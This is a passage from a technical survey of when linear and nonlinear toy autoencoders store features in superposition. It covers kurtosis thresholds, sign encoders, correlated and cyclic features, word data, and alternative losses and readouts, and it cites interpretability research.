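In simulations with $k = 3$, 6,000 features and 10 or 15 hidden dimensions, the optimized gain was proportional to $p$ for very rare features, as the theorem predicts. For more common features, the simulations were inconclusive about whether the gain follows the lower bound, and the correct order there is an open problem. The theorem is about the best possible weights. The directions in the lower bound come from a finite-field construction, and Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner doubt that gradient descent would find anything so structured.

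### A threshold in the fourth moment

Scherlis and colleagues kept the variance at 1 from the start and obtained a loss in which the distribution of the features enters through a single number. Their model does not reconstruct its input. It has to compute the weighted sum of squares $\sum_i v_i x_i^2$, and does so by squaring $m$ hidden numbers, adding them up and adding a bias. For independent features with mean zero and kurtosis $\kappa$, the expected loss is

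$$(\kappa - 1)\sum_i\big(\lVert W_i\rVert^2 - v_i\big)^2 + 2\sum_{i\ne j}(W_i\cdot W_j)^2 .$$

At $\kappa = 3$, the Gaussian value, both sums have weight 2. If every $v_i$ is also 1, the loss is twice that of the linear autoencoder. A larger $\kappa$ increases the penalty for storing a feature too weakly but doesn't change the penalty for interference.

The triangle arrangement gives the threshold. Suppose there are three features with $v_i = 1$ and two hidden dimensions. Storing two features at right angles and dropping the third costs $\kappa - 1$. A triangle with the best length for its directions costs $3(\kappa-1)/\kappa$, which is smaller exactly when $\kappa$ is above 3:

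| | $\kappa$ | Drop one feature | Triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian features | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| $\pm10$ in 1% of inputs | 100 | 99 | 2.97 |

Scherlis and colleagues prove more generally that if $\kappa$ is at most 3, an optimal solution gives $m$ features one dimension each and drops the others, and that if $\kappa$ is above 3, features of similar importance share dimensions.

Rarity raises $\kappa$, but a feature can also have a high $\kappa$ without being sparse. For active values spread uniformly around zero, $\kappa = 9/(5p)$, which exceeds 3 when $p$ is below 0.6 and equals 6 at $p = 0.3$. A feature with a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and heavy tails, also has a kurtosis of 6, although it is practically never zero. The quadratic model has the same loss on both kinds of features for every choice of weights. It gains from a large fourth moment, and sparsity is one way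 to produce that.

The kurtosis threshold of 3 is specific to this model. In the ReLU model with two toy features and one dimension, storing the features as an antipodal pair gives the same loss as dropping one of them at $p = 4/7$, where the kurtosis is only about 2.1. Scherlis and colleagues found a similar overall pattern in trained models that used ReLU or other activation functions instead of squares. At low kurtosis, these models switched sharply between storing and dropping a feature, while at higher kurtosis, features shared dimensions.

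### A nonlinear encoder is not enough

In the ReLU and power models, the nonlinearity acts on the outputs. Moving it to the hidden layer and keeping the decoder linear removes most of the advantage. Refinetti and Goldt (2022) note in *The dynamics of representation learning in shallow, non-linear autoencoders* that such a model can't have a lower error than PCA. A linear decoder with $m$ hidden units can only produce outputs in an $m$-dimensional subspace (shifted by any bias). The closest point to the input in that subspace is its projection, and projection is a linear operation, so a nonlinear encoder can at best match it.

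They also found that equations derived for Gaussian inputs accurately predict how such autoencoders train on the CIFAR10 photographs, which are not Gaussian. The covariance is evidently enough to describe this kind of training, even though the network is nonlinear.

Kögler, Shevchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Compression of Structured Data with Autoencoders*, tested sparse data with the variance fixed at 1. Their encoder keeps only the sign of each hidden number, and the decoder is linear. They chose the sign function because a network with a smooth activation could shrink its encoder weights until the activation is nearly linear and the network behaves like PCA.

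In their main result, each feature is zero with probability $1-p$ and otherwise Gaussian with variance $1/p$. For a large number of features, they prove that gradient descent follows the same path as on dense Gaussian data and ends at the same error per feature,

$$1 - \frac{2r}{\pi},$$

where $r = m/n$ is the compression rate. At $r = 0.5$ this is 0.68 for every $p$. (A linear model, which keeps the sizes of the hidden numbers as well as their signs, reaches 0.5.)

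The exact argument for linear models does not cover this result, because the error of a sign encoder contains averages such as $\mathbb E[x_i\,\text{sign}(h_j)]$, which the covariance doesn't determine in general. Sparsity still doesn't affect the error here, because each hidden number sums contributions from a great many features, and that sum is close to Gaussian whether or not the individual features are sparse. The proof makes this precise by treating a sparse feature as a Gaussian feature multiplied by a random mask, and showing that the effect of the masks averages out.

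#### Where the averaging fails

The averaging depends on every hidden unit mixing many features. A network can also give each hidden unit a single feature, and then the error depends on the shape of that feature's distribution. For independent features with variance 1, Kögler and colleagues calculate the error of this arrangement as $1 - r\,(\mathbb E|x|)^2$. The variance does not determine the average size $\mathbb E|x|$. For the sparse Gaussian data it is $\sqrt{2p/\pi}$, so the one-feature arrangement never has a lower error than the mixed one.

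For features equal to $\pm1/\sqrt p$ or zero, $\mathbb E|x| = \sqrt p$ and the error is $1 - rp$, which is below the Gaussian value when $p$ exceeds $2/\pi$, or about 0.64. In simulations with 200 features and $r = 1$, the trained encoder was a random-looking rotation at $p = 0.3$ and had one feature per hidden unit at $p = 0.7$. At $p = 0.8$, the error fell to the Gaussian value of 0.36, stayed there for a while, and then dropped to 0.2. Kögler and colleagues conjecture from such runs that training always reaches the better of the two arrangements.

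Sparsity still affects this network when the covariance is fixed, but in the opposite direction from the intuition about rarity. The network does better than on Gaussian data only when features are common. Below $p = 0.64$, its error does not depend on sparsity.

#### Adding a nonlinear output

Kögler and colleagues then applied an adjustable function $f$ to each output of the same network. This isolates the effect of the output nonlinearity, since the data, the encoder and the covariance stay the same.

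For a random rotation as the encoder and its transpose as the decoder, they prove that each output before $f$ behaves like

$$\mu x + \sigma g, \qquad \mu = r\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}, \qquad \sigma^2 = r\Big(1-\frac{2r}{\pi}\Big),$$

where $x$ is the true feature and $g$ is independent Gaussian noise. The best $f$ returns the average value of $x$ given this noisy number. If $x$ is Gaussian, that average is a multiple of the noisy number, so $f$ is linear and the error stays at $1 - 2r/\pi$. If $x$ is usually zero, a small output is probably noise, and the best $f$ pulls it towards zero.

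For sparse Gaussian data, the calculated error with the best $f$ is lower than the Gaussian value at every $p$ between 0 and 1. Trained networks with 100 features and $p = 0.4$ matched the calculation. Their weights had the same orthogonal structure as on dense Gaussian data, so the improvement came from the function applied to the outputs. A three-layer decoder reduced the error further, close to the lowest any decoder can reach when the encoder is a random rotation.

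They repeated both tests on CIFAR10 photographs of dogs. They whitened the images, so that the pixels were uncorrelated and had equal variances, and then set pixels to zero at random. With a linear decoder, and each pixel set to zero with probability 0.7, the error after training matched $1 - 2r/\pi$, as if the pixels had been dense Gaussian noise. With a nonlinear output and 60% of the pixels set to zero, the error was lower than on the unmasked images.

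The test on photographs shows that the result doesn't depend on perfectly independent features. But the masking was artificial, so the sparsity did not come from the photographs. The theory also relies on large networks and on an encoder that throws away all magnitudes, so its error formulas are a poor guide to the ReLU toy model.

### Different weights without a lower loss

Higher moments can also change what a network learns without improving its reconstruction. In the data that Conde Mendes and colleagues designed, one of two directions does not show up in the covariance. In their main example, the random number for the visible direction is Gaussian, and the number for the hidden direction is $-\sqrt2$ when the Gaussian number is within about 0.67 of zero and $+\sqrt2$ otherwise. The product of the two numbers averages to zero, but the hidden direction's number is high exactly when the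 square of the Gaussian number is large, so the dependence appears in a third-order moment.

Their autoencoder has a single hidden unit, tied weights and a linear decoder. With a weight vector of length 1 and $z = w\cdot x$, an activation function $\sigma$ gives a squared error of

$$\lVert x\rVert^2 - 2z\,\sigma(z) + \sigma(z)^2 .$$

For a linear unit, the last two terms reduce to $-z^2$, which brings in only second moments. Other activation functions bring in higher moments, but not all of them. Tanh is odd, meaning $\tanh(-z) = -\tanh(z)$, so the error is the same for $x$ and $-x$. Third-order moments change sign between $x$ and $-x$, so they cancel. Accordingly, in experiments with 2,000-dimensional data, a tanh unit missed the hidden direction, while ReLU and several smoother functions found it.

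When the lowest informative moment is of fourth order instead, the theory predicts the reverse, with tanh finding the direction and ReLU missing it. For ReLU, the last two terms of the error equal $-\text{ReLU}(z)^2$. On data symmetric around zero, its average is half that of $-z^2$, which depends only on the covariance. A nonlinear activation function therefore does not guarantee that higher moments, or sparsity, will affect the weights.

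With a linear decoder, none of these units can reconstruct the data better than the linear one, for the reason Refinetti and Goldt give. The advantage appeared in a separate task, which used the learned weights to predict which side of the hidden direction an input lies on. Predictions from the linear autoencoder's weights were no better than chance, while those from the networks that had found the direction had substantially fewer errors.

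## Equal and correlated features, where directions can overlap

Feature directions can overlap in a linear model when the features are equally valuable or correlated. Overlap doesn't lower the loss in the first case, but can lower it a great deal in the second.

### Ties between equal features

Ties in $I_i v_i$ allow best solutions besides the right-angled one. If all $n$ features are uncorrelated, with importance 1 and the same variance $v$, then every orthogonal projection onto an $m$-dimensional subspace is a best $M$, each with loss $v(n-m)$.

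This is easiest to see when $n = m+1$, so that the model has to drop just one direction, given by a unit vector $u$. The reconstruction matrix is $M = \mathbf 1 - uu^\top$, and the loss is the variance of the data along $u$. For equal, uncorrelated features, that variance is $v$ whichever way $u$ points.

Take three features and two dimensions. Ignoring $u = (0,0,1)$ drops feature 3 and keeps the other two at right angles. Ignoring $u = (1,1,1)/\sqrt3$ gives

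$$M = \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac23 & -\tfrac13 & -\tfrac13\\ -\tfrac13 & \tfrac23 & -\tfrac13\\ -\tfrac13 & -\tfrac13 & \tfrac23\end{pmatrix}.$$

This is the triangle again, with its directions shortened from 1 to $\sqrt{2/3} \approx 0.82$. Each output has an error of $\tfrac19 v$ because its feature is stored too weakly, plus $\tfrac19 v$ of interference from each of the other two. That makes $\tfrac13 v$ per output and $v$ in total, exactly the cost of dropping one feature. (The full-length triangle cost $1.5v$.)

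The columns of $W$ form a *Parseval frame* when its rows are orthonormal, or equivalently when $W^\top W$ is a projection of rank $m$. If $N$ such vectors in $m$ dimensions all have the same length, *Parseval frames with n+1 vectors in R^n* (2013) gives that length as $\sqrt{m/N}$, which is $\sqrt{2/3}$ for the triangle. A theorem in *Sparsity-Aware Learning and Compressed Sensing* (2012) states that Parseval frames are exactly the orthogonal projections of orthonormal bases onto smaller spaces. The triangle is the projection of three perpendicular unit vectors onto the plane that makes the same angle with each of them.

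Sparsity doesn't break the tie. Suppose the features have mean zero and are so rare that at most one is ever active. The triangle loses a third of the squared value whenever any feature is active, while dropping feature 3 loses the whole squared value but only a third as often, so the average loss is the same. Elhage and colleagues argue that $(1,1,1)$ is the best direction for a ReLU model to ignore when features are sparse, but for a linear model it is no better than any other.

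#### What training does with a tie

With equal features, the gradient formula for tied weights simplifies to

$$\nabla_W L = -4v\,(\mathbf 1 - WW^\top)\,W .$$

Each step of exact gradient descent therefore multiplies $W$ from the left by an $m \times m$ matrix, which can't change the subspace that the rows of $W$ span. The model ends up with the same subspace it had at its random initialization, and in a random subspace nearly every pair of features overlaps.

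Anyone who trains a linear model on equal features should expect many non-zero off-diagonal entries in $W^\top W$. This pattern looks like superposition, but the loss is no lower than with $m$ features at right angles. The first toy experiment avoids this problem by using features of decreasing importance. In a later experiment with 400 equal features and 30 hidden dimensions, Elhage and colleagues found that even ReLU models learned arbitrary directions when the features were dense, because nothing then singles out the feature axes.

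A small difference in importance breaks the tie between solutions. If the third feature's importance is 0.99 instead of 1, the triangle has a loss of $0.997v$ and dropping that feature gives a loss of $0.99v$, so the right-angled solution is again the only best one. With tied weights, two features with the same $I_i v_i$ but different importances also can't share a dimension at the minimum loss, because the $M$ required is not symmetric.

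More encoders tie for the minimum loss when the encoder and decoder are separate. Shi and colleagues show that for equal, uncorrelated features, any full-rank encoder, even one with random directions, reaches the minimum of $v(n-m)$ once it has its best linear decoder. Their *superposition benefit* is the loss of the best right-angled encoder minus the loss of the encoder in question, each with the best decoder of a chosen kind. With linear decoders, the benefit is zero for every full-rank encoder if the features are equal and uncorrelated. If the variances differ, it can be negative but never positive.

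The same limit applies to how well the features can be recovered. In the triangle, every feature has an $R^2$ of $\tfrac23$. With right angles, two features have an $R^2$ of 1 and the third has 0. Both sets of scores add up to 2. For uncorrelated features and a linear decoder, the sum cannot exceed the number of dimensions, $m$, so overlap can spread the total over more features but can't increase it.

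### A correlated pair

Correlation removes that limit. Take two features with importance 1, variance $v$ and correlation $\rho$, and one hidden dimension:

$$\Sigma = v\begin{pmatrix} 1 & \rho\\ \rho & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The data have variance $v(1+\rho)$ along $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, where the features rise and fall together, and $v(1-\rho)$ along $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, where they move in opposite directions. If $\rho$ is positive, the best linear model keeps only the first direction, which has the larger variance, so $W \approx [0.71, 0.71]$. Apart from the bias, each output is then the average of the two features.

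| | Loss | $\rho = 0$ | $\rho = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep feature 1, guess the mean of feature 2 | $v$ | $v$ | $v$ |
| Keep feature 1, predict feature 2 from it | $v(1-\rho^2)$ | $v$ | $0.36v$ |
| Store the shared direction | $v(1-\rho)$ | $v$ | $0.2v$ |

Predicting feature 2 from feature 1 requires a separate decoder. With tied weights, a feature whose direction is zero receives nothing from the hidden layer, so keeping only one feature gives a loss of $v$ however strong the correlation. Whenever $\rho$ is between 0 and 1, sharing the dimension beats keeping one feature, with either tied weights or a separate decoder. At $\rho = 0.8$ each feature has an $R^2$ of 0.9, for a sum of 1.8 in a single dimension. The sum for two uncorrelated features could not exceed 1.

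To see why interference helps here, consider the error on one output, measured from the means:

$$x_i - x'_i = (1 - M_{ii})\,x_i - \sum_{j\neq i} M_{ij}\,x_j .$$

The first term is the part of the signal missing because the model stores the feature at less than full strength. Interference reduces the error if it resembles the missing part. In the shared arrangement, half of $x_1$ is missing and the interference is half of $x_2$. At $\rho = 0.8$, this interference reduces the error from $0.25v$ to $0.1v$. A feature stored at full strength has no missing part, so interference can only make its output worse.

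If $\rho$ is negative, the best directions are opposite, $W \approx [0.71, -0.71]$, and the loss is $v(1-|\rho|)$. This antipodal pair is strictly better than dropping a feature, though the two options tie when the features are uncorrelated.

#### Correlation that depends on sparsity

Sparsity can change a correlation, and then it does affect how much a linear model gains from overlap. Elhage and colleagues link toy features in two ways. In a correlated set, all the features are active together or absent together, with independent values. In an anticorrelated set, at most one is active at a time. For a pair of each kind, the correlations are

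$$\rho_{\text{together}} = \frac{3(1-p)}{4-3p}, \qquad \rho_{\text{never together}} = -\frac{3p}{4-3p}.$$

With one hidden dimension, the best linear model leaves these shares of the variance unexplained:

| $p$ | Always together: $\rho$ | Share left | Never together: $\rho$ | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 20% | −0.60 | 20% |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 13.5% | −0.08 | 45.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.75 | 12.6% | −0.008 | 49.6% |

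An independent pair would leave 50% at every $p$. When correlated features are rare, most of their variance comes from switching on and off, which they do together, so their correlation rises. For a pair that never occurs together, the correlation shrinks towards zero when the features are rare, because the presence of one only rules out a feature that was almost certainly absent anyway.

The right-hand columns fit poorly with the intuition about rarity. Features that never occur together are ideal for sharing a dimension in a ReLU model, because an antipodal pair reconstructs them perfectly at every $p$. But the linear model gains from this arrangement only when the features are common. In both columns, a pair of Gaussian features with the same $\rho$ would leave the same share.

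In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) distinguish two reasons for features to share dimensions. *Incidental* interference arises between unrelated features that rarely or never occur together, such as marine biology and abstract algebra. *Structural* interference arises between features with a real relationship, such as the days of the week. For rare features, the incidental kind has almost no effect on the covariance, so a linear model can exploit almost none of it. A linear model can use a real relationship between features if it appears as correlation.

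### Many features in few dimensions

With more features, the gain can be much larger than for a pair. Imagine twelve features, one for each month, whose values depend on a single random angle $\theta$:

$$x_k = \cos(\theta - 30^\circ k), \qquad k = 1, \dots, 12 .$$

Every $x_k$ is a combination of $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$, so the covariance matrix has rank 2. Two hidden dimensions are enough to reconstruct all twelve features without error. The best $M$ has entries

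$$M_{jk} = \tfrac16\cos\big(30^\circ (j-k)\big),$$

which places the feature directions around a circle in calendar order. Each feature supplies one sixth of its own output, and interference from the other eleven supplies the remaining five sixths.

Prieto and colleagues give the general rule that if the rank of $\Sigma$ is at most $m$, the best linear model makes no error. The interference on feature $i$ must then equal $(1-\lVert W_i\rVert^2)\,x_i$, the missing part of the signal. They call such interference *constructive*. If $\Sigma$ is only close to low rank, some error remains from the directions the model ignores.

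None of this requires sparsity. The twelve features above are almost never zero. If all of them were zero in 99% of inputs and ten times as large in the other 1%, the covariance would be the same, and so would the best $M$ and its perfect reconstruction.

#### Linear and ReLU models on cyclic data

Prieto and colleagues tested a noisier version, with 12 binary features. For each input, they picked a point on the calendar circle, gave the months near it a higher probability of being active, and drew each feature separately. The separate draws give every feature some variance of its own, so a perfect reconstruction needs all 12 dimensions.

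The linear models learned the top $m$ principal components at every width $m$, with all 12 features arranged according to the cycle. The ReLU models did much the same below six dimensions. From six to ten dimensions, they switched to antipodal pairs and relied on the ReLU to remove the negative interference. Six is the smallest number of dimensions that can give each of the six pairs its own dimension, which probably explains why the switch occurred there. At 12 dimensions, both kinds of model stored all the features at right angles to one another.

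So a tight bottleneck can make a ReLU model behave like a linear one. Weight decay also favours the linear solution, even when a ReLU is available, because it penalises squared weights. A ReLU removes interference best when each feature direction has a length of about 1, so the squared weights add up to roughly the number of stored features. In a projection they add up to $m$. For the 12 features in six dimensions, the total is 12 for the antipodal pairs and 6 for the projection.

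### Words in real text

Prieto and colleagues then studied features with natural correlations. They took the 10,000 most frequent words from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, leaving out common function words such as prepositions. Each feature is 1 if its word appears in a block of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs, and 0 otherwise. They trained ReLU models on about 1.6 million of these blocks, in a setting they call Bag-of-Words Superposition.

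With 200 hidden dimensions, the word directions formed clusters by meaning, such as sports, verbs and proper names. At 800 dimensions the clusters were weaker, but weight decay restored them. This fits the account of constructive interference, since related words tend to occur together. Even words with an $R^2$ below 0.3 fell into sensible clusters, so the clusters don't show that the model stores the words well. Presumably the model had learned what these words have in common with their neighbours and little else.

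Some words were reconstructed mostly from context. "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members had an $R^2$ above 0.5 on real text, but close to zero when each was the only word in the input. In 81% of the held-out blocks that contain "Beatles", the other words improved its reconstruction. A negative bias and the ReLU also kept the "Beatles" output at zero when similar words appeared without "Beatles" itself.

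#### Linear and non-linear superposition

Prieto and colleagues use these experiments to distinguish two kinds of superposition. An overlapping feature is in *linear superposition* if a linear decoder can recover it with an $R^2$ of at least $1-\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance, and in *non-linear superposition* if only a non-linear decoder can. The pair with $\rho = 0.8$ is in linear superposition for any $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 or more.

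In a ReLU model with 1,000 hidden dimensions, the directions of the twelve months formed a circle in calendar order, as did the principal components of the month data. No two of these directions were at right angles, and a linear decoder recovered the months with an $R^2$ of 0.98, so they meet the definition of linear superposition.

This finding is weaker than it may sound, because any overlap counts, however small, and as Shi and colleagues point out, the definition can hold for a set with no more features than dimensions. Twelve months would easily fit into 1,000 dimensions at right angles, although the same dimensions must also represent thousands of other words. Shi and colleagues therefore add a *packing degree*, the largest number of features that meet the definition together, divided by $m$. Only a value above 1 means that the model holds more recoverable features than dimensions.

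Another model, with 800 dimensions, provides a more informative count. With a threshold of $R^2 = 0.5$, Prieto and colleagues found 522 words in linear superposition, all of them among the most frequent, and 4,073 in non-linear superposition. That is about 0.65 words per dimension for the linear group and about 5.7 for both groups together. The threshold is generous, since even uncorrelated features can reach 0.5 with a linear decoder by sharing dimensions in pairs. In this model, the ReLU accounts for nearly all the words represented beyond one per dimension.

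In the text data, one could also easily mistake an effect of correlation for an effect of sparsity. When Prieto and colleagues used longer blocks of text, more words were active in each input, and fewer principal components were needed to explain 95% of the variance. A linear decoder could then reproduce more of the ReLU model's output. Sparsity and covariance changed together, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sparsity. For a linear model, the derivation shows that changing sparsity while keeping the covariance fixed would have no effect.

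### Is this superposition?

Elhage and colleagues say their baseline linear model "does not exhibit superposition". When they trained ReLU models on three correlated pairs, the features formed a hexagon at high sparsity, with the members of each pair side by side. As the features became denser, each pair collapsed into its principal component. They suggest that PCA and superposition are complementary strategies that trade off against each other, with PCA suited to correlated features and superposition to sparse ones.

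Prieto and colleagues, by contrast, write that "PCA can be viewed as a form of superposition" when features are correlated. They argue that the earlier experiments missed this because the differences within each pair still had considerable variance. PCA then mapped both features in a pair to the same point, making them indistinguishable. Months arranged on a circle also share dimensions, but they have twelve distinct directions in two dimensions.

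The disagreement is mostly about what counts as a feature. Suppose that $a$ and $b$ are strongly correlated and the model stores $(a+b)/\sqrt2$. We can say that it stores one variable and discards another, $(a-b)/\sqrt2$, in which case there is no superposition. We can also say that it stores two features along overlapping directions and recovers both fairly well. The second description is more natural if the features were fixed in advance, as words are. The first is appealing if we suspect that the list of features was wrong and that, for instance, the twelve months in the cosine example are really two numbers.

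Common summaries don't distinguish between features and principal components. Guo and colleagues, for example, write that a linear network can represent at most $m$ features orthogonally, and that its optimum is a principal-component projection onto the most important features, with the rest discarded. These statements agree for uncorrelated features, but when features are correlated, the projection generally keeps part of every feature and discards none completely.

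By the purely geometric definition, linear models can have superposition, but they profit from it only if the features are correlated.

The choice of words makes no difference to the role of sparsity. For a given encoder $W$, the best linear decoder recovers feature $i$ with

$$R_i^2 = \frac{\Sigma_i^\top W^\top (W\Sigma W^\top)^{-1} W\,\Sigma_i}{\Sigma_{ii}},$$

where $\Sigma_i$ is the $i$-th column of $\Sigma$ and $W\Sigma W^\top$ is assumed to be invertible. Once $W$ is fixed, the covariance alone decides whether a feature is in linear superposition. If the word data were replaced with Gaussian data of the same covariance, the 522 words would keep their linear scores under the same encoder. The 4,073 would no longer be in superposition at that threshold, because no decoder can beat a linear one on Gaussian data.

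## Losses, readouts and samples for which sparsity does matter

A linear model can gain from sparsity if its loss excludes errors on absent features. The covariance argument also assumes squared error, outputs that are read without further processing, no penalty on the hidden activations, and exact averages over the data. If any of these conditions fails, sparsity can matter even though the map from input to output stays linear. Depending on the case, it can either encourage or discourage overlap.

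### Scoring only active features

Let $\delta_i$ be 1 when feature $i$ is active and 0 when it is absent, and use the loss

$$L_{\text{active}} = \mathbb E\Big[\sum_i I_i\,\delta_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2\Big].$$

The weight on each error now depends on the input. Suppose the features are independent with mean zero, and let $\xi$ be the value of an active feature. Output $i$ counts only in the fraction $p$ of inputs that contain feature $i$, and in those inputs any other feature is active with probability $p$. The best bias is zero, and the loss becomes

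$$L_{\text{active}} = \mathbb E[\xi^2]\sum_i I_i\Big[p\,(1-M_{ii})^2 + p^2\sum_{j\ne i} M_{ij}^2\Big].$$

The loss from dropping a feature still falls in proportion to $p$, but the loss from interference now falls in proportion to $p^2$, because interference only matters when features are active together, and false activations add no loss.

With the variance fixed at 1, $\mathbb E[\xi^2]$ is $1/p$, so interference has a weight of $p$ relative to dropping a feature. For Gaussian features, which are never zero, that weight is 1, which gives the ordinary loss. For sparse features with $p = 0.01$ and the same covariance, interference counts for a hundredth as much. The linear model's best weights therefore differ between the two data sets.

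With two equally important features and one hidden dimension, representing both features with $W = [1,-1]$ gives a loss of $2p^2\,\mathbb E[\xi^2]$, while dropping one feature gives a loss of $p\,\mathbb E[\xi^2]$. The first loss is lower when $p < \tfrac12$. Multiplying every entry of $M$ by $1/(1+p)$ reduces it to $2p^2\,\mathbb E[\xi^2]/(1+p)$, which is below the loss of dropping a feature at every $p$ less than 1.

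The same effect can occur when the loss gives errors on absent features a reduced weight $\omega$ between 0 and 1. Interference then adds $p + \omega(1-p)$ times as much to the loss as it ordinarily would, and the full-length pair has the lower loss when this factor is below $\tfrac12$. For very rare features, any $\omega$ below $\tfrac12$ is enough. With ten features per dimension, all stored at full strength and spread as evenly as possible, the factor has to be below 0.1.

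A loss that completely ignores absent features can be zero even when the outputs don't reveal which feature is active. Suppose a model stores any number of features along the same direction in one dimension, with $W = [1, 1, \dots, 1]$. If only one feature is active, every output equals its value. The output for the active feature is exactly right, and the loss ignores the errors in the other outputs.

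#### A hundred features in two dimensions

Roe and Goldstein (2025), in *Alternative Models of Superposition*, trained a linear model with 100 features and two hidden dimensions on a loss of this type. Each training example contained one target feature with a value between 0 and 1. Every other feature was present with a fixed probability, at a value between 0 and 0.1. The loss was the squared error on the target alone.

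With that probability set to 0.95, the model learned directions for all 100 features. Roe and Goldstein then switched on one feature at a time and found that the feature's own output was the largest for 31 of the 100. That number rose above 50 when the other features were always absent during training. Roe and Goldstein spent about 30 hours on the project and say they are not confident in the findings.

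The main run is weaker evidence about rarity than it might seem, because about 94 of the 99 other features are present in a typical example. Interference stays low because these features are weak. If the 100 directions had length 1 and were evenly spaced around a circle, interference on the target output would have a variance of about 0.045, whereas guessing the target's mean would give an error of 0.083. Under ordinary squared error, the same arrangement would do much worse than a model that returned zero everywhere. A single feature with value 1 would cause squared errors totaling 49 across the other 99 outputs, while the model that returned zero would have an error of 1.

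One commenter had tried nearly the same loss at Apollo, an AI safety lab, and had always found that ignoring inactive features made the task "unrealistically easy". A network has to store its features and also read them with little interference. Another commenter said that restricting the loss to the target felt like cheating, since the claim about linear models concerns reconstruction loss.

The reply from the post's side conceded that this setting is entirely different from the original linear model and that the experiment works because the target is selected. It rejected the word "cheating" because real networks may have effective ways of handling a lot of interference. The critic then explained that they objected only to applying the result to the original toy setting.

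The experiment refutes the unqualified statement that superposition never occurs in linear models, but not the claim about squared error on all outputs. How far the result applies to real networks depends on whether their later layers can disregard false activations. Those layers have no separate input indicating which features are absent, so this would have to be determined from the activations, which takes a nonlinear step.

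### Higher powers of the error

Raising the errors to the fourth power brings the fourth moment into the loss of a linear model. Take two independent, equally important features with variance 1 and fourth moment $\mu_4$, both symmetric around zero, and one hidden dimension. Dropping one feature costs $\mu_4$. If the features share the dimension and every entry of $M$ is $\tfrac12$, each output is wrong by half the difference between the features, so the loss is

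$$2\,\mathbb E\Big[\Big(\frac{x_1-x_2}{2}\Big)^4\Big] = \frac{2\mu_4+6}{8} = \frac{\mu_4+3}{4}.$$

| | $\mu_4$ | Drop one feature | Share the dimension | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian features | 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.50 |
| ±10 in 1% of inputs | 100 | 100 | 25.75 | 0.26 |

Sharing gives a lower loss in both rows, so overlap is better under this loss even without sparsity. Sparsity increases this advantage. The two options have equal loss only at $\mu_4 = 1$, when each feature is always $+1$ or $-1$.

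To see where the advantage comes from, suppose that one of two sparse features takes the value 10 while the other is absent. A model that dropped the active feature makes one error of 10. A model that shares the dimension makes two errors of 5, and does so whenever either feature is active, which is about twice as often. Weighted by frequency, the squared errors are $100$ for dropping and $2 \times 50$ for sharing, which is a tie. With fourth powers, they are $10{,}000$ and $2 \times 1{,}250$, so sharing gives the lower loss.

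The same comparison works for any exponent $q$. Sharing costs $2^{1-q/2}$ times as much as dropping a feature for the Gaussian pair, and $2^{2-q}(1-p) + p$ times as much for the sparse pair:

| Exponent | Gaussian features | Sparse features, $p = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.99 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.505 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.26 |

At $q = 2$ the sparse formula is $(1-p) + p$, and $p$ cancels. Below 2, sparsity makes sharing worse.

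With many features, sparsity can determine whether it is worthwhile to store them all at full strength in overlapping directions. In the earlier example of 1,000 features along random directions in 100 dimensions, the fourth powers of the errors from a single active feature add up to about 0.3, compared with 1 for a model that returns zero. This advantage is lost when several features are active, because their interference adds up. For features that are $\pm1/\sqrt p$ when active, storing all 1,000 at full strength gives a lower loss than keeping 100 at right angles only if fewer than about two are active on average. For Gaussian features, storing all 1,000 gives more than a hundred times the loss of keeping 100.

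A still more lenient criterion looks only at the largest error on any output. Shi and colleagues report a theorem by Garg and colleagues about inputs with at most $k$ active features, all with values between $-1$ and 1. A single linear map can reconstruct every such input to within $\varepsilon$ on each output if the number of hidden dimensions is of order

$$\frac{k^2\log n}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

For a fixed $k$, the number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, even without a nonlinearity. This is consistent with the failure under squared error, because squared error adds up the small errors on all $n$ outputs.

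#### Evidence from a nonlinear network

The exponent also matters in a trained nonlinear network. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, trained a network with 50 ReLU neurons and a linear decoder to compute $\text{ReLU}(x_i)$ for each of 100 features. Each feature was active with probability 0.02 and, when active, took a value between $-1$ and 1.

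The network learned half the features perfectly and ignored the rest under squared error, but learned all 100 about equally well under fourth-power loss. The standard deviation of the error across features, divided by its mean, was 0.999 for squared error and between 0.028 and 0.046 for the exponents 2.5, 3, 4, 6 and 8, with little variation over ten random seeds. A network that handles only half the features had about 28 times the fourth-power loss of the trained one.

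The trained network encodes each feature in five to seven neurons, and each neuron helps encode ten to twelve features. Its outputs are systematically too small. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim explain this as a response to interference, since smaller outputs mean less error on the many absent features. The shared linear pair likewise reduces interference by returning only half of each feature.

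An earlier version of this task seemed to show an advantage under squared error too. Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced that advantage to a term in the targets that mixed the input features linearly. Without this term, the network no longer beat simply handling half the features.

These experiments support the claim that the exponent affects whether features share neurons. They don't test the linear prediction, because the network and its targets are both nonlinear, and because they compare exponents at fixed sparsity.

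### Picking the largest output

Roe and Goldstein's test ended by picking the largest output, which is a nonlinear step. Doubling the input of a linear function doubles its output, but doubling all of a model's outputs doesn't change which is largest. Replacing the largest output with 1 and the others with 0 turns the triangle's $(1, -\tfrac12, -\tfrac12)$ into $(1, 0, 0)$, much as a ReLU would. Comparing each output with a threshold to report the feature as present or absent is nonlinear for the same reason.

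With this readout, two dimensions can in principle distinguish any number of features, provided that only one is active at a time. If all the directions have length 1, the overlap $W_j \cdot W_i$ is largest when $j = i$, so the active feature always has the largest output. But the margin is tiny when the directions are close together. With 100 evenly spaced directions, neighbours are 3.6° apart, and a neighbour's output is 0.998 times the correct one. If the neighbour is just over 0.2% longer, its output is larger than the correct one. Roe and Goldstein attribute their model's mistakes to such slightly longer neighbours.

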